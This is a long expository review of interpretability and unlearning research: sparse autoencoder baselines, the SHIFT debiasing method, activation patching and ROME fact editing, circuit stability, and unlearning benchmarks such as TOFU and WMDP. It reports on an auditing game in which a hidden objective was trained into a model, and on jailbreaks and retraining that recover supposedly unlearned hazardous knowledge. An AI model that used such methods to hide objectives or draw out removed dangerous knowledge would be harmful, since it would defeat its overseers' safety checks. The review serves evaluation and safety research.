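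The two autoencoder rows explain most of the failure at detection. The researchers scored 0.695 when they relied on the published labels and 0.917 when they used the labeled examples to search for the best latent, so a useful latent often existed but the label identified the wrong one. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels are partly to blame. But a classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914 on these texts, so a strong autoencoder score would have meant little here. The texts were written by a language model, which may have made the task easy for such a classifier.

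Jørgensen and Hansen revisited the steering result in May 2026 with better labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, and matched latents to tags such as "baseball". They kept the 50 best matches from each site and chose the steering strength separately for each latent. On several sites, autoencoders came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*. The autoencoders nearly matched prompting on whether the answer contained the concept, but prompting still had a higher overall score.

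This is good evidence that some latents control what their labels describe, and that Wu and colleagues had underrated them. The comparison with LoRA is weaker, because the LoRA score came from the original list of concepts. Prompting also did better on the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have too. The results for the 50 best matches show that an autoencoder contains latents that steer well, but a person who wants to steer towards a particular concept needs a latent for that concept. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering by latents as controlled damage to the model, and see its value mainly in research. They also think prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers train models to follow instructions, but that training is also a reason to use prompts.

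### Removing a gender bias

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), by Marks and colleagues, introduced a method called SHIFT, one of the best-known practical successes of sparse autoencoders. The team trained a linear probe on activations from Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the probe could learn gender instead of profession. It was only 63% accurate on a balanced test set.

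SHIFT finds the latents that most affect the probe's decision. A person reads examples of what activates each one and ablates those related to gender. The researchers can then retrain the probe on the biased data with those latents removed. Accuracy rose to 93%, the same as for a probe trained on balanced data. The method used no labels that separated gender from profession, so it looked like a real use for readable latents.

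*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* then questioned whether the task needed autoencoders. Marks and colleagues had ablated 55 latents from different parts of the network. Ten came from the start, before the network combines each word with the others. Ablating all 55 without retraining gave 88.5% accuracy, and ablating just these ten gave 85.6%. Ablating the other 45 gave 84%, but accuracy on the worst-served group, such as male nurses, fell from 76% to 58.5%. Most of the benefit for that group came from latents that could only be responding to individual words. *Sparse Feature Circuits* had itself shown examples of latents that detected "he" or female names.

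The critic also deleted gendered words (pronouns and titles such as "Mrs") from the biased training texts. A probe on the model's first layer then reached 93.7% accuracy on the balanced test, and 89.2% on the group it classified least accurately. A probe on the fourth layer, where the original probe had been, reached only 86.5%, so the result depends partly on the choice of layer. But with a different model, the critic got 92.7% from word representations alone, before the network had done any computation on the sentence.

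A reply under the post accepted the main criticism. SHIFT had worked as intended, since ablating the latents removed the information, but it had not beaten a simple alternative. The reply also raised the possibility, which I think matters more than the lost comparison, that SHIFT worked because it amounted to deleting gendered words. If so, it would fail wherever deletion fails.

Marks defended the idea behind the method but agreed that the result gives him less confidence in it. He thinks its value is in removing an unwanted concept when nobody has data that isolates it. His example is a model that may have learned to tell people what they already believe instead of what is true. No list of words to delete would separate these behaviours, and they produce the same answer whenever people's beliefs are right. That is a good reason to want such a method, but tests on the biographies can't establish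 that SHIFT would work in such a case. Another commenter doubted that the situation would arise often, since developers could put the same effort into making the missing data.

Researchers still use the task. In June 2026, *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* reported that a new way of choosing latents matched or slightly beat SHIFT on the same biographies. Deleting a few words can do about as well, so a score close to SHIFT's is weak evidence that a method can remove more complicated concepts.

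### Finding concepts nobody thought to look for

In all four comparisons, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains the poor results. When a task starts from a known concept, such as harmful intent, researchers can collect examples and train a probe on them. The probe uses the whole activation, while the autoencoder's reconstruction contains strictly less information, which puts the autoencoder at a disadvantage. But a probe can't suggest a concept that nobody has named. An autoencoder produces thousands of candidate concepts, and researchers can search them for ones that answer their question.

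Researchers may want to know what makes people click on a headline. They can take the sparse autoencoder latents whose activation predicts clicks and have a language model describe them. One study of headlines found latents for protest and economic inequality. In another study, Anthropic researchers asked which concepts a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. The concepts may be familiar. Researchers know what surprise is, but they may not have known that it predicts clicks. Peng and colleagues suggest that auditors could find unexpected biases in a model the same way.

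I find this distinction convincing as an explanation of why autoencoders lost to probes. Whether they are good at discovery is a separate question, which also calls for a comparison with simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in two well-known datasets by examining autoencoder latents. In a collection of sentences, a latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent for punctuation separated the two groups because the AI texts usually ended in a full stop. The team later found both faults with ordinary logistic regression. They found the wrong labels by reading the sentences where the classifier's predictions differed from the labels, and the punctuation difference by running the other classifier over ordinary text and checking what activated it most.

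A fault is easier to find when one already knows it exists, but the second method doesn't depend on this knowledge, since anyone can list what activates a probe. The autoencoder also kept an advantage on the grammar data. On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, probably because it had not learned from those labels. The DeepMind researchers weren't sure they would have noticed their question marks with linear probes alone. So the evidence from datasets slightly favours autoencoders, mainly as a convenient way to explore data.

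The test closest to safety work is an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in March 2025, in which investigators tried to uncover an objective that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Autoencoders looked impressive in the game, but Marks later reported that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning instead of their exact words, was a good baseline. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and that tasks on which interpretability beats other approaches are rarer than he had thought. Semantic search requires access to the training data, though, which outside auditors may not have.

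One commenter who replied to Marks compared autoencoders to clustering, which groups data without labels and often leads to hypotheses worth checking. He thought it was still unclear whether autoencoders lead to better hypotheses than methods that need only a model's outputs, or that don't require training an expensive autoencoder. He also thought these other methods may stop being enough as models become more capable, which is why he still considers interpretability worth pursuing.

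Discovering unknown concepts is also a smaller ambition than producing the complete list of features that some researchers had hoped for. A member of the DeepMind team wrote that discovery remains promising but is a weaker claim on its own. If a latent points to a hidden objective, an auditor can test the suggestion by other means. But if no latent points to one, the auditor has learned little, because the autoencoder may have missed it.

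## Locating a behaviour by intervening on the network

An auditor who finds a suspicious latent can't tell from activations alone whether the model uses it. So researchers began to change one part of the network, leave the rest alone and see whether the output changes. Neural networks suit this kind of experiment unusually well because a researcher can run the same text twice with a single number altered. Nothing else can then explain a difference in the output.

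An intervention shows only that altering part of the network can change the output, but researchers have repeatedly taken it to show that the network normally produces its output through that part.

### Activation patching, step by step

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer has *attention heads*, which move information from one word to another, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), which processes each word separately. Both add their results to a running total for each word, called the *residual stream*, from which later layers take their input.

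Activation patching swaps an activation between two runs of the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris".
2. Save the activation of one component, such as one layer's MLP.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but put the saved activation in place of the component's own.

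If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is. Researchers repeat this for every component to map where the information is.

### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a variant called *causal tracing* to find where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all the activations. They then added random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which would probably make it answer incorrectly. They repeated the noisy run many times, restoring a different saved activation each time. If restoring one brings back "Seattle", that activation probably carries the fact.

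The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last word of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's output at that word recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the end of its name.

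To test this, they tried to rewrite facts in the place they had found. Their method, ROME, treats one weight matrix in an MLP as a memory. The matrix turns a key (a vector for the subject) into a value (a vector for the stored information about it). ROME changes the matrix so that the Space Needle's key produces a new value that leads the model to output "Paris", while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

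After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96% when the researchers rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer remained more probable in 75% of cases, against 78% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 40%. ROME also worked best in the middle layers and at the last word of the subject, roughly the locations that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. People understandably found this convincing, since two quite different experiments seemed to agree.

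But both results were averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which ROME and its successor edit. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work better for the facts that tracing places there. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

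These last figures are less dramatic than they look. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and the choice of layer probably explains so much mainly because edits to the last layer fail. The tests with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, are more informative. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. Tracing helped most on an artificial task that closely resembled it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

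Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, which makes part of this result less surprising. But edits also worked in layers 1 and 25, so a successful edit is very weak evidence of where the fact was stored before. This matters beyond ROME because Hase and colleagues list many studies that had checked their claims about location by editing the network there. Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows which activations carry a fact as the model runs, and they credit it with revealing the role of the subject's last word, so that part of the original claim survives. Their results overturned the idea that tracing shows people where to edit.

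### Changing the output through an unused path

Researchers often suspect that an activation carries several pieces of information at once, so they patch only the part along one direction. If the direction is v, and the activations A and B have scores p_A and p_B along it, patching from A into B gives:

patched activation = B + (p_A − p_B) v

Subspace activation patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction and leaves the rest unchanged. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can change the output through a path the network doesn't otherwise use, even though it looks more precise than replacing the whole activation.

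Suppose a component's activation has two numbers, (d, e). The number d is 1 for landmarks in Paris and −1 for landmarks in Rome, but later layers use only e, which is 0 for every real input. The component therefore does not affect the answer.

Suppose we now patch from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) along v = (1, 1)/√2. The scores along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2, so patching adds √2 × v = (1, 1). The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). The output changes because e is now 1, a value it never takes on real inputs.

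Patching along v changes the output because v combines d and e. Activations vary along d, but this has no effect on the output. Changes along e would affect the output, but activations never vary in that direction. Patching along d alone gives (1, 0), and patching along e alone leaves (−1, 0), so neither changes the output. Replacing the whole activation also gives (1, 0), so this coarser method correctly shows no effect here, while the more precise patch along v wrongly shows one.

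Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but had seemed to contribute almost nothing.

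Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal in that MLP using *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as desired. They also searched the residual stream after layer 8, where the signal should be. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's log-odds preference for the right name. A 100% reduction removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it. They then removed the direction's *disconnected* part, meaning the part that the relevant later components don't depend on.

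| Location | What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, layer 8 | Direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, layer 8 | Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream | Trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | Direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
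| Residual stream | Whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the residual stream works with or without its disconnected part, but the direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without it. Disconnected directions are common in MLPs. This MLP computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. I think this is their best evidence, because a layer with random weights can't have learned anything about names.

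The same mechanism may explain why fact editing works in the wrong layers. In layers 20–35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along a single direction, and almost all of that effect disappears without the direction's disconnected part. An edit can therefore change the model's answer in a layer that doesn't store the fact, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored.

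### What the two sides still dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, from the group that developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). Their main argument is that the test for disconnected parts also rejects good directions. They use a toy network from the original paper that turns a number x into (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass the test, but it fails.

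The direction's disconnected part is (0, −0.4, 0.8), which adds nothing to the output because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching with only the connected part gives 1.8, a fifth of that change.

This calculation uses the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), but the patching formula needs a direction of length one, and this vector is shorter. Rescaling it closes the gap, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would widen it. The rescaled patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the good direction passes. But the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes, because the output depends on only one direction and the connected parts of both candidates point the same way. The toy network therefore supports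 a weaker objection, that the test can't always distinguish a good direction from a misleading one.

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP result matters much, since the patch flipped only 4.2% of answers. A patch can halve the log-odds without changing any answer, for instance by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 small starts far from a tie. Its average preference for the right name corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction in the log-odds would bring these down to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, because three like it would change the answer.

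The criticism of the second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may produce only one particular answer, and Wu and colleagues wouldn't expect it to work on other facts. The experiment on names didn't have this problem, because its test sentences used different names, objects and templates from those used in training.

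Both groups expect the effect to be common in MLPs, and both find the signal about the names in the residual stream after layer 8. They disagree about how to interpret directions like the one in the MLP. Wu and colleagues call such a direction a simple fact about the geometry of activations, and would count well-supported examples as evidence of hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel out and that the patch separates. They think this unlikely, because it would have to happen in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. They also admit that their toy network is inconclusive, since a change of coordinates there turns the misleading direction into the faithful one. In a real network, a similar change would mix up different components, so their case depends on treating heads and MLPs as natural units.

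I find Makelov and colleagues more convincing about where a model stores information, since a method that finds the information in a layer with random weights hasn't located anything the model learned. If the question is only which changes to an activation could alter the output, Wu and colleagues' description is fair.

### The indirect-object circuit

The sentence about Mary and John has since become a standard test for methods that look for circuits. Wang and colleagues call the task *indirect object identification*. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of such sentences, and they traced this to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Of the three main classes, one detects that a name has occurred twice, one steers later heads away from that name, and one, the *name movers*, copies the remaining name to the output.

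The evidence for the individual steps was fairly detailed. To test whether the name movers copy names, the researchers fed them each name and checked whether it was among the five words their output favoured most. The name was among those five in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Researchers also asked whether the circuit as a whole accounts for the behaviour. A circuit is *faithful* if it does the task about as well as the full model. To measure this, they ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the circuit's output with the full model's. If the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one are 3.5 for the full model and 2.8 for the circuit alone, one simple score is the ratio, 80%.

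The score depends on what replaces the ablated components. Setting them to zero gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation. Replacing each activation with its average over other sentences avoids this, but the average keeps whatever those sentences have in common. If they all repeat a name, the average still contains the information that a name occurs twice, so the circuit does not have to detect the repetition itself. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

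Miller and others reported in 2024 that results are sensitive to choices such as the replacement value. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) cites their report and describes an experiment on a task where Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to name a year later than a given one. The circuit's answers differed from the full model's on 19% of inputs when the replacement was an average over all positions, and on 41% when it was a separate average for each position. The method picked a different circuit in each case, so the gap between the figures combines a change in the circuit with a change in the scoring.

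Wang and colleagues report that their 26-head circuit fails the hardest of their own tests. Wu and colleagues later repeated part of the analysis by patching along trained directions. The heads that mattered most were largely the ones Wang and colleagues had named, but none could flip the model's answer alone, and in layer 9 it took up to 11 of the 12 heads to get the full effect. A head can contribute a lot without flipping the answer, but the work still seems to be spread more widely than a diagram of 26 heads suggests. The claim about which heads matter most has held up better than the impression that each step depends on only a few heads.

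### Circuits that change with the data

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Newer methods estimate how much each connection between components matters, average the estimates over a dataset and keep the strongest connections. Méloux and colleagues tested how stable the resulting circuits are, using three tasks and three small models. They drew 100 new datasets by sampling with replacement from the original one and ran the procedure on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of shared connections by the number of distinct connections across the two, so identical circuits score 1. The average overlap was 0.561 for the resampled datasets and about 0.8 when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones.

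Part of the variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of each connection typically varied from one sentence to the next by about half its average size. The fast approximations that most methods use added noise, often making the variation larger than the average effect.

The choice of settings mattered even more. On the task with years, six of seven configurations gave circuits whose answers differed from the full model's on 19–20% of inputs, so by that measure they were equally good. But one circuit had 10 connections, another had 28, and they shared only three (an overlap of 0.086). A researcher who ran only one configuration would have reported its circuit as the mechanism.

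The results on the sentences with two names are less telling. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for them in the same Llama model had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, and circuits that fail at the task are likely to differ from one another. The study also covers only one family of automated methods, so it doesn't refute the circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 when researchers resample the data.

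### Several explanations for one network

More data and better estimates would reduce the noise, but there may still be no single right circuit to find. Wu and colleagues give the simple example of x − x + x, which returns x. The first x could be the copy of the input, with the other two terms cancelling, or the last x could be the copy, with the first two cancelling. Experiments on the output alone can't distinguish between these descriptions.

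*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says that this problem is common in neural networks and cites two studies from 2025. Méloux and others searched toy models exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, some of them in random networks. Sutter and colleagues showed that methods for matching a network to a simple causal model can also find a match in random networks. A good match is therefore weak evidence unless the same search fails on a suitable null model. Other researchers have proposed formal hypothesis tests for circuits.

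A network can also contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. In GPT-2 small, some heads copy the right name only when the regular name movers are missing. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find these heads and called them *backup name movers*. Someone who ablates the regular name movers could therefore see little change and conclude that those heads hardly matter.

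The MLPs in GPT-2 small show a similar pattern. When Wang and colleagues ablated any single MLP except the first, the model still did the task well, but it failed when they ablated all the MLPs after the first. Their 26-head circuit keeps the MLPs in place, and they left studying the MLPs' role for later work.

To find such backups, researchers have to ablate components in combination. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million sets of three. Nobody can test every combination in a large model, so if a model still works without a component, that is weak evidence that it doesn't normally use that component.

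## Scores for unlearning and for safety that hid failure

*Unlearning* is training meant to remove specific knowledge or abilities from a model, but a model that stops answering questions on a subject may still contain the answers. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the knowledge in the network, where a jailbreak can bring it out. A jailbreak couldn't recover knowledge that unlearning had really removed. Unlearning could also protect privacy, for instance when someone asks a company to delete their personal data.

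The surest way to remove the influence of certain documents from a model is to retrain it from scratch without them. This usually takes too much compute, so researchers alter the finished model and test it on two groups of questions. The *forget set* covers the knowledge they want to remove, and the *retain set* covers the knowledge they want to keep. Guessing scores about 25% on questions with four options, so the ideal result is about 25% on the forget set and no loss on the retain set.

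### The main benchmarks and a leading method

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test small enough that retraining is practical. The researchers had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then trained a model on this material. Because the authors are invented, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. An unlearning method has to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest. The researchers compare the result with a model that never trained on the forgotten authors.

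One of Maini and colleagues' scores, the *truth ratio*, is the average probability the model gives several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives a paraphrase of the right one. If these are 0.1 and 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, and the model still gives the truth a higher probability even if it no longer repeats the original answer. A model that was never trained on text about the author should have a ratio closer to 1. Maini and colleagues tried four existing methods and found that none unlearned effectively.

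*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a safety benchmark of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge close to dangerous information, because publishing the dangerous information itself would help attackers. The retain set comes mostly from MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects.

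Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, CUT, which works on activations. The researchers run the model on "You are a novice at penetration testing" and on the same sentence with "an expert", then subtract the second activation from the first to get a vector h. They train the model to make this loss small:

‖new(hazardous) − (old(hazardous) + c·h)‖² + α‖new(harmless) − old(harmless)‖²

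Here "old" and "new" are the original and altered models' activations on a text, and c and α are constants. The left-hand term pushes activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice, and the right-hand term keeps activations on other text close to their original values. Suppose the old activation on a hazardous text is (2, 0, 1) and c·h is (−3, 1, 0). The target is then (−1, 1, 1), and the left-hand term starts at 9 + 1 + 0 = 10. Training reduces this term by moving the activation away from its original value.

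The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B, an open model, with three older methods for comparison. MT-Bench is a test of conversation.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |
| SCRUB | 45.2% | 38.4% | 53.7% | 7.09 |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 |
| SSD | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% | 5.48 |

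The new method was the only one to bring accuracy on both hazardous subjects near chance, and it lowered the MMLU score by only 1.5 points. Linear probes on the altered model did only slightly better than guessing, which Li and colleagues took to mean that the method does more than hide the information. An automated jailbreak that broke the original model within 50 steps still got only gibberish from the altered one after 2,500, although they tried it on only one question from each of two fields. The altered model also did badly on 122 especially sensitive questions that they had kept private.

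They also reported weaknesses. Scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply, so the method removed too much. The method also doesn't stop anyone who has an open model's weights from teaching the model the material again.

The researchers who later challenged these results tested RMU, a revised method from another version of the same paper. RMU also disturbs activations on hazardous text and preserves them on other text, but it pushes the hazardous-text activations in a random direction instead of towards a novice's activations. The team that developed RMU reported similar scores on Zephyr-7B: 31.2% on WMDP biology, 28.2% on WMDP cyber and 57.1% on MMLU.

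### Not saying and not knowing

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal as zero mutual information between the weights after unlearning and the right answer. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose a second model were trained in a world where it dates from 1949, and both models were then made to forget the date. If unlearning had removed the fact, nobody could tell from the weights which model came from which world. A low score on questions about the date is much weaker evidence of removal, since a model can also score low by refusing, producing nonsense or avoiding the right option.

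Before this definition, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, had shown how much the two can differ. They tested a version of Llama 2 that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter, using text with the books' names and terms replaced by generic ones. Eldan and Russinovich had asked GPT-4 to grade how familiar the model's continuations of Harry Potter passages seemed, and by this score familiarity had fallen by 77%.

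Some of the new tests supported the method. Familiarity with the books stayed below the original model's in Spanish and Russian, and the training worked better than telling the original model to act as if it didn't know them. Jailbreaks and short summaries of the story brought back only part of the familiarity.

But when Lynch and colleagues asked trivia questions instead, the altered model did slightly better than the original on short answers and nearly as well on two-option questions. For easy questions, probes could read the right answer from its activations as accurately as from the original's. The method had trained the model to avoid the books' vocabulary, and the familiarity score rewarded that avoidance. The method had also unintentionally made the model less familiar with English mythology.

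Lynch and colleagues also trained the model on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the text, and its familiarity with the books came close to the original model's. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge, because the model may have learned the material from those sentences.

### Training on other facts

Deeb and Roger designed a test that avoids this problem. They collected facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then trained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't teach a model the year of another, so if the model can again answer questions about the held-out facts, it must still have known them after unlearning. Their *recovery rate* is the altered model's accuracy on the held-out facts after this training, divided by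 the original model's accuracy after the same training.

They tried RMU and two other methods on historical dates, academic questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Whenever a method reduced the model's general accuracy by 5% or less, the recovery rate was at least 88%. The test also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that the WMDP team had released.

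The recovery rate overstates how much knowledge came back, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 70% and the altered one 61.6%, the rate is 88%, but the altered model has recovered about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing. That is still far more than a model without the information could achieve. On the historical dates, recovery stayed high even when RMU was strong enough to reduce general accuracy to 25%.

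Probes can miss knowledge that an unlearned model still has. Li and colleagues' probes had recovered almost nothing from the CUT model, and Deeb and Roger note that probes also do badly on RMU models, which people can still jailbreak. CUT and RMU both work by disrupting activations, and a probe can find only what appears in the activations, so the information can remain in the weights while the probe finds nothing. Probing would have caught the failure in the Harry Potter model, but models like these can still pass that test.

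Deeb and Roger found one partial exception. They taught a model random birthdays for invented people, then tried to remove them with three unlearning methods. Two of the methods had recovery rates below 35% on these facts, when guessing alone would give at least 25%. They suspect that facts learned in a short extra round of training are easier to erase than facts learned during pretraining. TOFU also teaches its facts in an extra round, so a method that succeeds there may fail on the knowledge that developers most want to remove. But they tried only one dataset of this kind, and RMU's recovery rate was high even on the birthdays.

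Their test can prove that information survived but not that it is gone. A method that hid every fact in a different part of the network might pass. To see whether the test could detect fine-grained hiding, they built a model that withheld some people's birthdays but gave other people's. Under the test, its accuracy on the withheld birthdays rose from 35% to 83%.

### Ordinary questions that break the scores

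Some of these failures show up without an attacker. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate forget and retain sets and 31% used TOFU or WMDP. Real questions can concern both sets at once, so the team tested the effect of small changes to the benchmarks.

One test on TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, put two questions in the same prompt, one about an author the model should forget and one about an author it should remember. A model that had never seen the first author invented an answer to the first question and got the second right. One unlearned model refused both questions. Another system, ECO, which uses a classifier to recognise forbidden questions, answered both correctly, including the one it should have forgotten.

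For WMDP, they replaced one wrong option in ordinary exam questions with "SARS-CoV-2". The right answer was still there, and the original model generally did slightly better with the change. The score of the model altered with RMU fell by 28% across MMLU, to near chance. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites later work that explains such failures by arguing that unlearning can turn words from the forget set into triggers that spoil answers to harmless questions. This is plausible for RMU, whose loss function trains the model to produce unusual activations whenever hazardous text appears. The retain score hadn't shown the damage because its questions rarely contained such text.

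Thaker and colleagues also showed that a filter can score almost perfectly on TOFU even though the model behind it has forgotten nothing. Their filter searches each question and answer for the full name of an author the model was supposed to forget and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with an apology. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forget set and none of the retain set. They point out that filters can be useful in practice, but a filter for exact names would be easy to get around.

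The ECO classifier had learned an even less useful rule on WMDP. The testing software introduces each question with its subject, and the names of the harmless subjects often contain the word "college". When the team deleted this introduction, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing between two classes.

Li and colleagues had warned that relying on WMDP alone could give "a false sense of model safety", and the other benchmarks came with similar warnings. Thaker and colleagues found that most later papers still cited the benchmarks as measures of success. The warnings had little effect because researchers needed a score for each new method, and these were the scores everyone else reported.

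### Harder access and real absence

Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not require removing dangerous knowledge from a model. If a company keeps the model on its own servers, the company controls who can train it further, and making the knowledge hard to reach may stop most people who want it. Li and colleagues intended their method mainly for this situation. They suggest serving the altered model to the public and giving approved researchers the original. Unlearning adds much less protection once anyone can download the weights.

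Even when a model stays on a company's servers, someone has to find out how hard it is to get at the knowledge. Nobody can try every jailbreak, and Deeb and Roger mention that people broke RMU with hand-written jailbreaks after it had withstood many automated ones. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* still cites a 2024 study by Łucki and colleagues as the most comprehensive test of this kind. That study concluded that unlearning is about as robust as ordinary safety training, because both mostly hide knowledge. The claim that these methods remove knowledge has therefore been overturned, though they do lower a model's score on direct questions, with some damage to nearby subjects.

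Filtering the training data aims to keep information out of a model entirely, so that none remains hidden in it. In Deeb and Roger's test, a model that had never seen a set of random birthdays got at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after training on the others, so there was almost nothing to recover. A filtered model should give a similar result for any fact that the filter catches in every document.

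Deeb and Roger considered filtering and retraining impractical because pretraining datasets are so large. That objection is strong for a finished model but weaker for one that a developer is about to train anyway. Li and colleagues object that users can put the knowledge back through further training. Filtering also has the same boundary problem as unlearning, because much of the dangerous material is close to ordinary virology or computer security. A strict filter would remove useful knowledge, and a loose one would let some hazardous text through. A low WMDP score would therefore be no better evidence for a filtered model than for an unlearned one. The test on held-out facts would be more informative, provided the developers also ran it on an unfiltered model for comparison.

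Scoring has changed only in part. *BLUR* (2025) is a benchmark built around overlap between the forget and retain sets. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) also measures the highest accuracy reached with any of several jailbreaks, and tests general knowledge with questions close to the boundary of the forbidden topic. But *Distinguishable Deletion* (May 2026) and *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) still measure success on WMDP by accuracy on its questions and on MMLU, using the same Zephyr model as in 2024.

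### Safety scores that rise with general ability

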